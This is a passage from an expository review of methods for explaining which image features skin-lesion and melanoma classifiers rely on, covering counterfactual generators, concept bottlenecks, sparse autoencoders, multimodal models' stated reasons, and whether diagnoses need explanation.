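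The team then counted how often the dermatologists noted each difference. The team assigned a difference to the malignant or the benign side if it was at least twice as common there as on the other side.

This procedure avoids the guesswork that saliency maps involve. DeGrave and colleagues made three kinds of saliency map for one of the classifiers and learned only that it might be focusing on the lesion. The counterfactual images for the same classifier differed in features that a dermatologist could name, such as redness, several colours of pigment or a blue-white veil.

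The counts do not rank the features by importance. A slight tint might change a score greatly but be too faint to notice, and a feature that few lesions have will rarely appear in the list.

### What the dermatologists found

The dermatologists noted darker pigmentation of the lesion in most of the image pairs, and it was the most common difference for every classifier and both kinds of photograph. Darker pigmentation made a malignant answer more likely, as it would for a dermatologist, except that ModelDerm tended to rate darker lesions as more benign on dermoscopic images. ModelDerm was trained only on clinical photographs, so this result may not reflect how it performs on those.

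Other differences also matched signs that dermatologists use. On dermoscopic images, atypical pigment networks counted towards melanoma for DeepDerm and both apps. A larger number of colours usually counted towards melanoma on both kinds of image. The blue-white veil was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC. These results add evidence that the classifiers use colour. The tests of the ABCD rule found little sign of this, but their measure of colour was crude.

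The features of the surrounding skin were less consistent:

- Brown spots made some classifiers more likely to answer "malignant" and others more likely to answer "benign".
- Hair usually went with benign answers on dermoscopic images, but could go with malignant ones on clinical photographs.
- Prominent skin grooves went with benign answers for Scanoma and ModelDerm, and the dermatologists rarely noted them for the others.
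- A pink tint could push the answer either way, depending on the classifier.

Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) quotes Roxana Daneshjou, one of the study's senior authors, suggesting that a classifier might have learned to use hair because many melanomas in its training set happened to be on hairy skin. This would explain why a classifier treats hair as a sign of cancer, but on dermoscopic images hair usually made a benign diagnosis more likely, which would require the opposite imbalance. Hair can also indicate where on the body a lesion is, and brown spots can indicate age or sun exposure, so DeGrave and colleagues do not dismiss all these features as errors, but they consider dependence on lighting or colour balance almost certainly undesirable.

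Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference overall in clinical photographs, and it consistently went with malignant answers. It was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin. In some pairs the darker area was next to the lesion and made it look larger, in some it was a shadow, and in others all the skin was darker. The generators cannot separate skin tone from lighting or camera exposure, so the study does not show whether the classifiers respond to skin tone itself. If they do, they may give more false alarms on dark skin.

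The dermatologists mostly agreed with the classifiers about which of two images looked more malignant. They agreed most with Scanoma, although other classifiers diagnosed real photographs more accurately. A classifier that uses features the way a dermatologist does is therefore not necessarily better at diagnosis.

### Shifting the colour of 20,260 photographs

A pink tint is one of the few features on the list that a computer can change exactly without a generator. DeGrave and colleagues converted all 20,260 ISIC images to a colour system that separates brightness from tint. They shifted each image's tint by a fixed amount in different directions, without changing the brightness coordinate, and ran the classifiers again.

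The results matched what the dermatologists had noted. DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign, and Scanoma scored them as more malignant. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, enough to change a lesion scored 0.6 from "malignant" to "benign" at a threshold of 0.5. The Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) quotes Alex DeGrave, the study's lead author, as saying that pinkness could come from an image's lighting or colour balance. Two clinics with different lamps could therefore get different diagnoses for the same mole.

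The check confirms that these classifiers use the tint, because only the tint changed in the photographs. It also makes the rest of the list more credible, because the generators and dermatologists had correctly identified the tint and the direction of its effect. But the researchers had no similar way to add or remove a pigment network or a veil, so their evidence for those features still depends on the generators.

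### Explaining one network with another

The generator that alters the images is also a neural network, so Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that using it to explain a classifier means explaining one black box with another. An altered image may reflect the features the classifier uses or the changes the generator can easily produce.

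Their alternative needs no generator. For a lesion that the classifier labels benign, the software finds the most similar reference image that the classifier labels malignant. It identifies a small set of pixels in that image that is enough to produce the malignant label. It then selects a patch of the benign lesion and shifts its pixel values step by step towards those of the identified pixels until the classifier's label changes. If that fails, it tries a larger patch.

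Kelly and colleagues compared their method with two generative methods on 277 lesion images that a classifier had labeled benign. Their method changed the classifier's answer for 67% of the lesions when there was a limit on how far the altered image could differ from the original. The generative methods succeeded more often only when they could make larger changes. One of them turned different lesions into images that looked much alike, and the other sometimes produced an image of a completely different lesion.

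This is a good reason to be careful with generators, but it doesn't discredit the 2023 study. The lesion collection had only 1,250 images, very few for training a generator, whereas DeGrave and colleagues had used 20,260 dermoscopic images and discarded flawed results. The smallest change that alters an answer may also be of little use to a doctor. A small patch of altered colour might change the output because the network has never processed anything like it, just as a grey square can in an occlusion test. Kelly and colleagues say that their altered images don't need to be medically plausible, because the aim is to examine the classifier and not the disease. They haven't yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

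### Seven dials for dermoscopic signs

The better answer to the objection is to test the whole procedure on networks for which the right answer is known. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. They used a different kind of generator, a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

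Their generator has seven adjustable inputs, one for each sign on the seven-point checklist: pigment network, blue-whitish veil, blood vessels, pigmentation, streaks, dots and globules, and regression. "Pigmentation" here means blotches of pigment, which score highest when irregular. They trained the generator on images from the 2020 ISIC set, which has no expert labels for the signs, so another network estimated the labels.

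To test a classifier, the researchers turn one dial from 0 to 1 and keep the other six dials and the starting noise fixed. This produces a series of pictures of what should be the same lesion, in which one sign increases. They record how much the classifier's melanoma logit changes from the first picture to the last, and repeat this for many lesions. They use four groups of starting points, two with dial settings copied from real benign lesions and real melanomas, and two with more extreme artificial settings.

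At first, about 80% of the pictures had colours outside the normal range for real photographs. The researchers traced this to the average colour of the starting noise, and correcting that colour reduced the share to 7–13%.

A second network, trained on the experts' labels in Derm7pt, then measured how each dial changed the signs. The dials for pigment network, blood vessels, pigmentation and regression each raised their own sign more than any other dial did. The dials for veil, streaks, and dots and globules failed this test.

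Even the four successful dials changed other signs. On the realistic starting points, the pigmentation dial raised the second network's reading for pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but it also raised the readings for streaks by 3.2 and for the blue-whitish veil by 7.2. A classifier's response to a dial therefore can't be attributed only to the sign the dial is named after.

### A control that learned the wrong sign

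A control classifier is a network trained on a known target. If the network has learned to detect blood vessels, a good test of its features should identify blood vessels. Rahman and colleagues wrote their pass rule into the software before they ran the first test. For each control, the dial for its target had to have the largest positive effect in at least three of the four groups of starting points.

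They first trained two control networks, one for pigmentation and one for the blue-whitish veil. They trained each to separate the quarter of the training images with the highest estimates for its sign from the quarter with the lowest. The pigmentation control passed, but the veil control failed in all four groups, which made the whole procedure invalid under the procedure's own rule.

The problem was largely the control. Almost no image in the collection has a clear veil (only 41 of 33,126 had an estimate of 0.5 or more), so the "high" quarter consisted mostly of images with hardly any veil. The two quarters differed by 0.33 standard deviations in veil, but by 1.22 in blood vessels and 1.12 in pigment network. A network could therefore learn to separate them mostly by vessels and pigment. The dials for vessels and pigmentation moved the network's output most, by 4.9 logits each, compared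 with 1.2 for the veil.

The concept-vector method passed the same faulty control. The researchers had used the same veil estimates to choose the method's example images, so those images had the same unwanted differences in vessels and pigment. A method can therefore pass a control because both contain the same mistake.

### Matched controls

Rahman and colleagues then built better controls for the four working dials. For each sign, they paired images that had high estimates with images that had low ones. The two images in a pair had the same melanoma label and similar estimates for the other six signs. Paired images differed by at least 2.1 standard deviations in the chosen sign and by at most 0.16 in any other. They trained four networks for each of the four signs, 16 in all.

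The dials identified the right sign in all 16, and concept vectors did so in 11. The researchers set the new pass rules after the first failure but before running these tests.

The same network had estimated the signs for both the generator and the controls, so a shared error could have helped the dials pass. The researchers therefore made another set of controls with the second network's estimates. The 12 dials for pigment network, blood vessels and pigmentation all passed, but there were too few suitable pairs to test the dials for regression. This second check isn't fully independent, because both networks learned the signs from Derm7pt.

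A simple regression of each control's output on the estimated signs in unaltered photographs also identified all 16 targets. This was an easy test for regression, which goes wrong when signs occur together, because matching had removed most of that overlap. Since regression did equally well, the 16 successes with the dials show that they can find a feature when it is the main thing a network has learned, but not that altered images are better than correlation.

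### Why a concept-vector score can jump from 0 to 1

Part of the trouble with concept vectors comes from the layer where researchers usually apply them. At the end of many convolutional networks, the derivatives of the logit are the same for every photograph, so the score can only be 0 or 1. Which of the two it is depends on the sign of

$$S = \sum_j v_j w_j,$$

where $v$ is the concept vector and $w$ holds the network's final weights.

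With the veil vector from earlier, (2, 1), a network whose weights are 0.5 and −0.99 has $S$ = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and a score of 1. If the second weight is −1.01 instead, $S$ is −0.01 and the score is 0. The two networks are almost identical, and the veil direction has almost no effect in either. When Rahman and colleagues ran a standard software package with its default settings, 95.8% of its scores were exactly 0 or 1.

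This can't explain all five failures, because four involved vision transformers, which do not end this way. Rahman and colleagues tested only two layers per network, so a different layer or a different version of the method might have done better.

### Networks trained on shuffled diagnoses

Controls with a known target show whether a method can find a feature that is there. It is just as important to check what the method finds when a network has learned nothing about melanoma. Rahman and colleagues trained 18 networks on the same photographs after shuffling the melanoma labels so that they had no connection to the pictures.

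The dials still produced "significant" positive effects in 13% of the tests on these networks. Four of the 18 would have passed as pigmentation controls, and one as a pigment-network control.

The significance test was too easy to pass. It checked whether one network's output shifted consistently across dozens of generated lesions. Any network that processes images may respond consistently to a large change such as darkening, even if it has learned nothing useful from training. Its output would then depend on darkness, but for reasons unrelated to diagnosis.

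The size of the response is more informative, provided it is scaled to how much the network's output normally varies. The first shuffled-label network's logits hardly varied, even between real photographs. Its largest response was only 2% of a melanoma classifier's typical response, so it seemed to pass easily. When the researchers divided each network's responses by the normal spread of its logits, the figure rose to 47%.

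They then measured how far the response to the correct dial exceeded the response to any other, again relative to the normal spread. By this measure, nearly all the matched controls for pigment network, vessels and pigmentation did better than every shuffled-label network. The regression controls did not, so results from the regression dial are much less trustworthy.

### What moved the melanoma scores

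Turning up the pigmentation dial raised the melanoma logit in all 15 classifiers that the team trained on ISIC 2020 images, by an average of 3.12. An increase of that size multiplies the odds of melanoma by about 23, enough to raise a probability of 5% to 54%. The same dial raised the logit in all six classifiers trained on HAM10000, by an average of 4.01.

In the six ISIC classifiers that the researchers tested first, the effect was 1.01 times the normal spread of the outputs. The average for the shuffled-label networks was 0.23, but the most responsive of them came close to the ISIC classifiers. Their 95th percentile was 0.88, though this figure is rough because there were only 18 shuffled-label networks.

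The other dials gave weaker or less consistent results. The regression dial raised the logit by 2.17 in the first six ISIC classifiers, but by only 0.53 in the HAM10000 classifiers. The pigment-network dial had almost no average effect in the ISIC classifiers. The blood-vessel dial had little effect in the ISIC classifiers and lowered the logit in the HAM10000 classifiers.

Because the dials overlap, Rahman and colleagues tried to work out which changes in the pictures shifted the logit. They fitted a weighted sum that predicted each shift from the measured changes in the seven signs and in average colour. For the pigmentation dial, pigmentation accounted for 0.4 to 1.4 logits, depending on the classifier, and colour accounted for about as much. The accidental veil accounted for at most 0.5, so it was probably not the main cause.

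The same analysis suggests that the classifiers respond to blood vessels. Turning up the dial for vessels raised the logit through the vessels themselves but lowered it through unintended changes in other signs. These effects partly cancelled out, so the total effect alone would suggest that vessels hardly mattered.

These are rough estimates, because the measured changes explained only 10% to 29% of the variation in the logit changes. The rest came from unmeasured features or from effects that a weighted sum can't capture. The pigmentation dial clearly raises melanoma scores, partly by making pigment darker and more blotchy, but much of its effect remains unexplained.

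### Where the two studies agree

Together, the two studies make a good case that melanoma classifiers use the pigment of the lesion. DeGrave and colleagues trained generators against each classifier and had dermatologists describe the results in their own words, while Rahman and colleagues used one generator with fixed controls and no dermatologists. These methods differ enough that a flaw in one would be unlikely to produce the same result in the other.

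The two methods agree less closely than the shared word "pigmentation" suggests. The dermatologists recorded that lesions had become darker, while the dial was supposed to add blotches. Both methods could be detecting a response to darkness, a much cruder feature than the irregular blotches on the checklist. Rahman and colleagues also found that darker images in general tended to get higher melanoma scores. Darkness is relevant, since melanomas tend to be dark, but a network that uses it will have trouble with a pale melanoma or a very dark harmless mole.

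They also agree that colour beyond the lesion's own pigment affects the scores. The colour-shift experiment shows this most directly.

The two studies differ on pigment networks, which mattered for three of the five classifiers in the first study and hardly at all in the second. Image resolution may be one reason. Rahman and colleagues used pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, fewer than a fifth as many as Inception v3 receives, and the thin lines of a pigment network can blur at that size. The matched controls learned to separate images with high and low estimates for pigment network at this resolution, so some information about it must remain. But that information may have been less useful to classifiers trained on such small pictures than to the apps and DeepDerm.

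It's also uncertain whether the dial produced atypical pigment networks, the kind that worry doctors. On expert-labelled images from another hospital, the second model could barely tell atypical pigment networks from typical ones (AUC 0.58), and no dermatologist checked the generated images.

The generated images also lack much of what the classifiers use. The classifiers trained on ISIC 2020 had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.91 on real photographs, but only 0.63 to 0.68 at separating generated melanomas from generated benign lesions. The experiments may therefore miss important features that the generator did not reproduce properly.

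The 2023 study used better images and had dermatologists assess them, but there were only two dermatologists and both belonged to the study team. They could report only differences that people can see and describe. Rare objects, such as the coloured patches in photographs of children's moles, would seldom have appeared in the 192 photographs they assessed. Nobody has tested the study's full procedure, including the dermatologists' descriptions, on a set of control classifiers like Rahman's.

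The classifiers are also getting old. DeepDerm uses a design from the mid-2010s. ModelDerm dates from 2018, and its developers declined to release the later version approved in Europe. Rahman and colleagues trained their own classifiers, but started from standard networks pretrained on ImageNet. Neither study tested a model pretrained on millions of skin images, such as PanDerm.

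## Do foundation models and models that state their reasons show which features they use?

These models show only in part which features they use. Some newer models output clinical signs, named features or written reasons along with a diagnosis, but the names are often wrong, and a written reason may have had no effect on the diagnosis. The most convincing results still come from changing the image and measuring how the model's output changes.

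### Signs first, diagnosis second

A concept bottleneck model diagnoses in two steps. One network turns the photograph $x$ into a score for each clinical sign, and a second, usually much simpler, receives nothing but those scores:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = h(\hat{c}).$$

Here $\hat{c}$ is the list of sign scores and $\hat{y}$ is the diagnosis. In a bottleneck, information from the photograph can reach the diagnosis only through the sign scores. A linear probe also predicts signs, but from an already trained network that may not use them for its diagnosis.

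Suppose the second step computes a melanoma logit of −3 + 2 × veil + 2 × atypical network + 1 × streaks, and one lesion's scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The logit is 0.7, which gives a probability of 0.67. A doctor who sees no veil can set that score to 0, which lowers the probability to 0.25. In *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) treat such corrections as a main advantage of the design. They built a model that accepts them for both dermoscopic and clinical photographs.

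The formula settles whether this model uses its veil score. It does not settle whether the score measures a veil.

### What a checklist cannot separate

Even perfect sign scores would not always determine the diagnosis. In Derm7pt, the labels for the seven checklist signs form 305 distinct profiles, and 50 of these are shared by lesions with different diagnoses. Those 50 profiles cover 306 images, or 30.3% of the collection. A model that receives only these labels must give the same diagnosis to every lesion with the same profile, so it cannot get all 306 right.

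The model's error rate can be lower than 30.3%, because it can choose the more common diagnosis for each profile. If eight nevi and two melanomas share a profile, answering "nevus" is right eight times out of ten, though it misses both cancers. The model must make at least one error on each of the 50 mixed profiles. With only two possible diagnoses, choosing the more common one produces at most 153 errors. The best possible accuracy on the whole collection would then be between about 85% and 95%.

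The limit is much lower when there are more diseases to distinguish. *DermKG* (Huang, Li and Lin, 2026) calculates it for SkinCon, which covers 113 diseases. SkinCon's 3,230 photographs have only 813 distinct label profiles, and the profile "plaque and erythema" alone fits 11.1% of them. A model given every label that chose the most common disease for each profile would be right 38.9% of the time. For nine broad categories the limit is 77.6%, but always answering "inflammatory" would be right 65.1% of the time. Both limits are optimistic, because the calculation uses the same diagnoses to choose the answers and to score them.

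Raising these limits would take more signs or finer grading of the existing ones, not better image recognition. This is consistent with the 1998 comparison, in which experts who judged the whole pattern identified more benign lesions as benign than either checklist did.

### What the bottleneck costs

On Derm7pt, restricting a model to named signs seems to reduce its accuracy only modestly. *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis* (2024) describes a model that combines named signs with extra unnamed units. It was 88.2% accurate with the unnamed units and 85.9% without them, and a standard bottleneck model also scored 85.9%. The 2.3-point gap is not much larger than the variation between runs, which was about 1.5 points.

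Adding a bottleneck to an already trained network can reduce performance more. One such method scored 75.8% in the same comparison, and a variant that lets some information bypass the signs scored 78.6%. In tests by Wu and colleagues, however, the variant with the bypass did worse, with an AUC of 0.875 compared with 0.890. These comparisons therefore don't establish how much the bypass helps.

A bypass also weakens the explanation. *DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) tested the same variant on several kinds of medical image and found that the unexplained part supplied 35% to 79% of the margin between the chosen diagnosis and its alternative. The named signs alone would therefore leave out much of the reason for the diagnosis.

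### How sign scores carry other information

The scores can also carry information beyond the features they are named after, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a network gives a veil score of 0.1 to benign lesions without a veil and 0.3 to melanomas without a veil. Both scores are below 0.5, so the network correctly reports "no veil" for all of them. But the second step can separate the melanomas from the benign lesions perfectly with a threshold of 0.2. The explanation would then attribute the melanoma diagnosis to a veil, although the lesion has none.

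Leakage also means that correcting a feature's score can make the diagnosis wrong. A doctor who rightly changes the 0.3 to 0 would change a correct diagnosis of melanoma to a benign one.

Training both steps together makes this more likely, because the loss then rewards sign scores for helping the diagnosis as well as for being right:

$$L = L_{\text{diagnosis}} + \lambda L_{\text{signs}}.$$

Wu and colleagues first train the model to score the signs, then train the diagnostic step with the rest frozen, and finally train nearly the whole model together. In the last stage, diagnostic errors can change the sign scores, which makes leakage possible but does not prove that it occurred.

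One test is to round every score to 0 or 1 and measure how much accuracy falls. A fall would suggest that the scores carry information beyond the named features, but a score of 0.9 rather than 0.6 might just reflect a larger or clearer veil, which a doctor would also consider. A better test is to add a ruler or ink beside the lesion and check whether the veil score changes.

A separately trained detector may not measure only its intended sign either. A veil detector, for example, can learn to respond to the darkness or blood vessels that accompany veils. Rahman and colleagues built matched pairs in which one network scored some signs as nearly equal, but another network trained on the same Derm7pt images scored them up to 0.90 standard deviations apart.

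Some bottlenecks use a general image-and-text model to score the signs without expert labels. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) includes skin lesions as a hard case because the numerical descriptions from two widely used networks, CLIP and DINO, separate the signs poorly. Automatically chosen signs can also fail to explain a diagnosis. In an example from *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), the leading reason that an existing method gave for diagnosing an ISIC lesion as "melanoma" was "cancer", which restates the diagnosis without showing which image features produced the "cancer" score.

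### Rewriting a foundation model's activity

A bottleneck starts with a list of signs, whereas a sparse autoencoder starts with a network's activity and looks for units that someone could name afterwards. It is a small network that rewrites the activity $h$ as a longer list $z$, in which nearly every number is zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from that list. Training minimises the rebuilding error,

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2, \qquad \hat{h} = Wz,$$

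while allowing only a few entries of $z$ to be active for each image. The hope is that each unit will then come to represent one recognisable thing.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two foundation models, the medical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3, using 909,873 CT and MRI images. The autoencoders had up to 8,192 units arranged in four nested sets and were trained to minimize the average reconstruction error across the four sets. The researchers then tested how well a few units could identify the anatomy in an image.

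Ten units reached an AUC of about 0.80, which is 87.8% of BiomedParse's full AUC of 0.907. This percentage makes the gap to the full model look smaller than it is, because random guessing, with an AUC of 0.5, would already reach 55% by the same measure. The result is still impressive for ten numbers in place of 1,536.

In a control test, the autoencoders could sometimes rebuild the activity of a BiomedParse with random weights almost as accurately as that of the trained model, but the resulting units had an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.65. Accurate rebuilding therefore does not show that the units represent anything useful.

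To name the units, the researchers gave MedGemma, a medical language model that accepts images, the images that activated each unit most strongly. A separate run of MedGemma then picked the right description from five for 83 of 100 DINOv3 units and 70 of 100 BiomedParse units, compared with the 20 expected from guessing. The test used the 100 units from each model that had seemed most consistent, and no medical expert checked the names. The scans showed normal anatomy, so the study does not show whether such units would represent signs of disease.

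The results for skin are less encouraging. Huang, McKay and Durr tested a concept bottleneck model that diagnoses from named units of a sparse autoencoder. Its balanced accuracy was 66.5% on seven classes of dermoscopic images, compared with 71.1% for a plain linear probe on a different foundation model. In an example from *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, the same kind of model gave "magnesium" and "ted" as its two leading reasons for diagnosing melanoma. A dermatologist could not check either reason against the photograph, though one example can't show how often this happens.

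### Names that fall on the lesion's edge

Another approach first chooses names for concepts and then tests whether they fit the classifier's activity. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (July 2026), Akash, Bhusal and colleagues had a language model suggest 25 short phrases for each diagnosis. BiomedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and their captions, then scored how well each phrase matched each part of a photograph. A small red circle marked the part being scored.

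This gives a map for each phrase. If $S$ contains the maps and $A$ is the classifier's activity at the same locations, the method looks for a set of activity patterns $W$ such that

$$A \approx SW^{\top}.$$

The maps stay fixed during this calculation. A phrase gets a large share of the explanation only if its map helps to rebuild the classifier's activity.

The researchers applied the method to a convolutional network they had trained on HAM10000. The named concepts fell mostly on the lesion's edge and the skin around it. For nevi, "irregular shape" and "skin irregularity" formed a ring while the pigmented centre stayed dark. For melanomas, "surrounding redness" and "scaly patches" fell on the margin and nearby skin. The main exception was basal cell carcinoma, where the concepts fell on the lesion itself.

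A further test suggests that the classifier does not diagnose lesions from the surrounding skin. When Akash and colleagues removed the named concepts from the network's activity, its predictions changed little. The deletion score, which is higher when removal does more damage, was 0.418 for dermoscopy and 0.954 for photographs of the retina. They think the classifier was still using the colours and pigment network inside the lesion, which the named concepts had mostly missed.

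Poor names probably aren't the whole explanation, because two rival methods that find patterns without naming them had even lower deletion scores on dermoscopy, at 0.366 and 0.254. The classifier may have several overlapping sources of evidence and still reach the same diagnosis when some are removed.

Akash and colleagues also tried the method on a vision transformer, the type of network PanDerm uses, with everyday photographs. The maps no longer matched the concepts they were named after. The map for "large ears", for example, covered an elephant's whole head. Removing the concepts had almost no effect, partly because this transformer bases its answer on a separate summary that the removal left intact. A method that works on a convolutional network may therefore be little help in understanding a newer foundation model.

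### Six axes that add up to a diagnosis

DDxBasis, the November 2026 method by Huang, McKay and Durr, avoids unexplained remainders by building a new classifier on top of DINOv3. The classifier learns 144 units, 12 for each of DINOv3's 12 layers, and groups them into a few axes. The version for skin has six. Each axis has two poles that favour different groups of diagnoses, and the logit for diagnosis $k$ is exactly

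$$z_k = b_k + \sum_{j=1}^{6} s_{jk},$$

where $s_{jk}$ is the evidence from axis $j$ and $b_k$ is a constant.

Suppose a lesion's melanoma logit exceeds its nevus logit by 1.2. Three of the six axes might contribute +1.5, −0.5 and +0.2, while the other three and the constants contribute nothing. In practice, about two axes supplied 80% of the evidence for a typical skin diagnosis. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 86.1% on the ISIC 2018 images, close to the best published results, so requiring an exact sum did not lower accuracy much.

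The sum accounts for all the evidence, but the names come from a separate step. For skin, the software uses MONET to compare images near each pole with a fixed list of terms. The researchers checked the names against 2,590 lesions in which dermatologists had marked five dermoscopic structures. Four of the five names they could check matched. A lesion's positions on the six axes predicted which structures it contained with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for its diagnosis alone. The axes therefore contain some information about the structures but are far from accurate at detecting them.

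The axes' names can be misleading if taken literally. The axis named "melanocytic versus keratinocytic" was decisive in 133 of the 134 cases in which the classifier mistook a nevus for a melanoma. Nevi and melanomas are both melanocytic, so the name cannot fully describe what the axis contributed to those errors.

The method worked better with a planted shortcut. The researchers drew a green dot on 90% of the melanomas and 5% of the other lesions in the training images. When they moved the dot to other diagnoses in the test images, balanced accuracy fell by about 25 points. Most of the dot's evidence for melanoma was on one axis, and removing that axis raised accuracy from 58.1% to 78.0%.

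An image-and-text model correctly named the relevant pole "a green dot", which it could do only because the phrase was on its list. A subtle difference between two cameras might also end up on one axis, but the software would give it the closest name on the list, which could be a clinical term.

### Reasons given in words

A language model can describe signs in its answer without being specially designed to do so. But it generates both the description and the diagnosis as text, and the signs it describes may not have influenced the diagnosis.

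The signs a model gives as its reasons may also be absent from the image. *DermAgent* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several systems could name the dermoscopic signs in 100 Derm7pt images, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed signs and false ones. GPT-5.2, an older general-purpose model, scored 53.9%, and the best system, the paper's own DermAgent, scored 65.1%.

DermAgent uses seven tools, including a skin classifier, a sign detector and a search of diagnosed cases, and records what each one returned. A doctor can see from the record, for example, that similar past cases had a different diagnosis from the classifier's. But the record doesn't show which image features led to the classifier's output.

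Another approach is to check an answer for contradictions. The evaluation in *DermoGPT* (2026) compares the signs, reasoning and diagnosis a model gives with reference answers, and deducts points if the reasoning contradicts the listed signs. The contradiction check can catch careless answers, but not an invented sign that fits the diagnosis, such as a blue-whitish veil listed with a diagnosis of melanoma.

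Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared a small version of MedGemma with its image encoder, the part that turns a photograph into numbers, in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (September 2026). Used alone, the encoder picked the diagnosis whose name best matched the image. It beat the full model on all four collections of skin images tested, by an average of 10.26 percentage points. On Fitzpatrick17k, for example, the encoder scored 28.4% and the full model scored 16.7%. The encoder therefore captured diagnostic information that the full model did not use well.

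The model also gave reasons that did not fit the photographs. It diagnosed a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, as basal cell carcinoma and described a "pearly or waxy" lesion that was not visible. When the researchers covered the lesions in 200 images, the model still gave a diagnosis for 88% of them, usually basal cell carcinoma, so its reasons for those diagnoses could not have come from the lesions.

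The model may still use the lesion when it is visible. When the lesion is hidden, the model may produce a guess because the prompt calls for a diagnosis.

When the model was asked to describe the image before deciding, it declined to diagnose 72% of the covered lesions, up from 12%, and its accuracy on Fitzpatrick17k rose from 16.7% to 24.8%. The share of its attention that went to the image while it wrote its answer also rose, from 2.85% to 3.98%. But attention is a poor measure of influence, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that proving the model relies on the image would take further controlled interventions. One could test whether the stated signs matter by changing "no veil" to "veil" in the description and checking whether the diagnosis changes accordingly.

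### Testing thousands of words

Visual concept ranking looks for the features behind a language model's answer without relying on the reasons it states. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, start with a list of about 20,000 common English words plus dermatological terms. The method has four steps:

1. An image-and-text model scores every photograph for every word.
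2. For each word, the software fits a weighted sum that predicts those scores from the language model's internal activity. The weights define a direction, much like a concept activation vector.
3. It calculates how much a small step in that direction would raise the probability of the answer "malignant".
4. It repeats the analysis on resampled sets of photographs and keeps only words whose effect is consistent, with a strict threshold because there are so many words.

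The score for word $k$ is

$$\psi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_k \cdot \nabla_{a_i} S_i,$$

where $v_k$ is the direction for the word, $a_i$ is the model's activity for photograph $i$, and $S_i$ is the logarithm of the probability of "malignant". Unlike the original concept-vector score, this one reflects the size of the effect as well as its direction.

The researchers first tested visual concept ranking on simple drawings, using small open models that they had trained to depend on known features. In the hardest test, a shortcut was associated with one answer in the training images and the opposite answer in the images used for the analysis. Visual concept ranking identified the direction of the shortcut's effect in 92% of 60 trials. A method that only correlated features with correct labels or outputs, similar to the one used with MONET, did so in 18%. Its results mostly reflected the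 association in the new images instead of what the model had learned.

The method failed for models trained to distinguish position (left from right or top from bottom), because its scores did not rise with the measured effect of moving the object. The 92% excludes these two cases. The results also depended on the choice of words. "Empty" and "striped" did not produce significant results, so the researchers used "loops" and "bars" instead. With a real photograph, nobody would know in advance which word to expect.

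They then applied the method to skin photographs from DDI. In one model, "tattoo" and "purpura" (bleeding under the skin) seemed to raise the predicted probability of cancer. The photographs that matched these words most strongly mainly showed blue or purple surgical ink. The words misdescribed the ink, but they helped the researchers identify it as a plausible shortcut.

To test the method, Janizek and colleagues added purple dots to generated pictures of skin. When the prompt contained no examples, the dots raised the probability of "malignant" on both light and dark skin. When the prompt included example photographs with diagnoses, the dots still did so on dark skin but not on light skin, as the method had predicted. So the features that such a model uses can change with the prompt, even though its weights stay the same, and a test of one prompt may not apply to another.

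In a second model, "collar", "neck" and "teeth" lowered the predicted probability of cancer, as did "hair", which mostly meant the scalp. Generated pictures with faces or scalps in the background also received lower cancer probabilities than those with plain skin. This is weaker evidence than the ink test, because generated backgrounds can also differ in lighting and framing. If the body site itself lowers the prediction, the model could miss cancers on the face and scalp, where sun exposure makes them common.

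The method needs access to a model's internal activity and gradients, so outside researchers cannot use it on commercial models available only through a company's interface. They can still add ink to a photograph and compare the model's answers with and without it.

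## Does a correct diagnosis need an explanation?

A doctor can reasonably act on a classifier's diagnosis without knowing which features produced it, if someone has tested the classifier on patients and cameras like hers. But she doesn't know whether a particular diagnosis is correct until the biopsy result arrives, and if the classifier clears the lesion, there may never be a biopsy. An explanation would be most useful if it helped her reject a wrong diagnosis. In experiments so far, explanations have made doctors slightly more confident and perhaps slightly more accurate, but nobody has shown that explanations help doctors catch the classifier's mistakes.

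### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Evidence that a treatment helps patients is often enough to justify using it, even when nobody knows why it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure how it works.

A plausible explanation can also be wrong and do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials showed that they were mistaken. Defenders of unexplained classifiers conclude that doctors should demand tests before explanations, and that choosing a less accurate classifier because it is easier to understand can lead to deaths. Suppose an interpretable classifier catches 85% of melanomas and an opaque one catches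 90%, with the same specificity. Among 1,000 patients with melanoma, the interpretable classifier would miss 50 more.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin's mechanism stays the same, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. This doesn't apply directly to a classifier with frozen weights, but the photographs it receives can still change, for instance when a clinic buys new lamps, and aspirin has no equivalent of this change. Véliz and colleagues add that aspirin's workings are a natural fact, whereas an algorithm's depend on people. Developers who could have chosen a more readable design are therefore partly responsible for not knowing what their program does.

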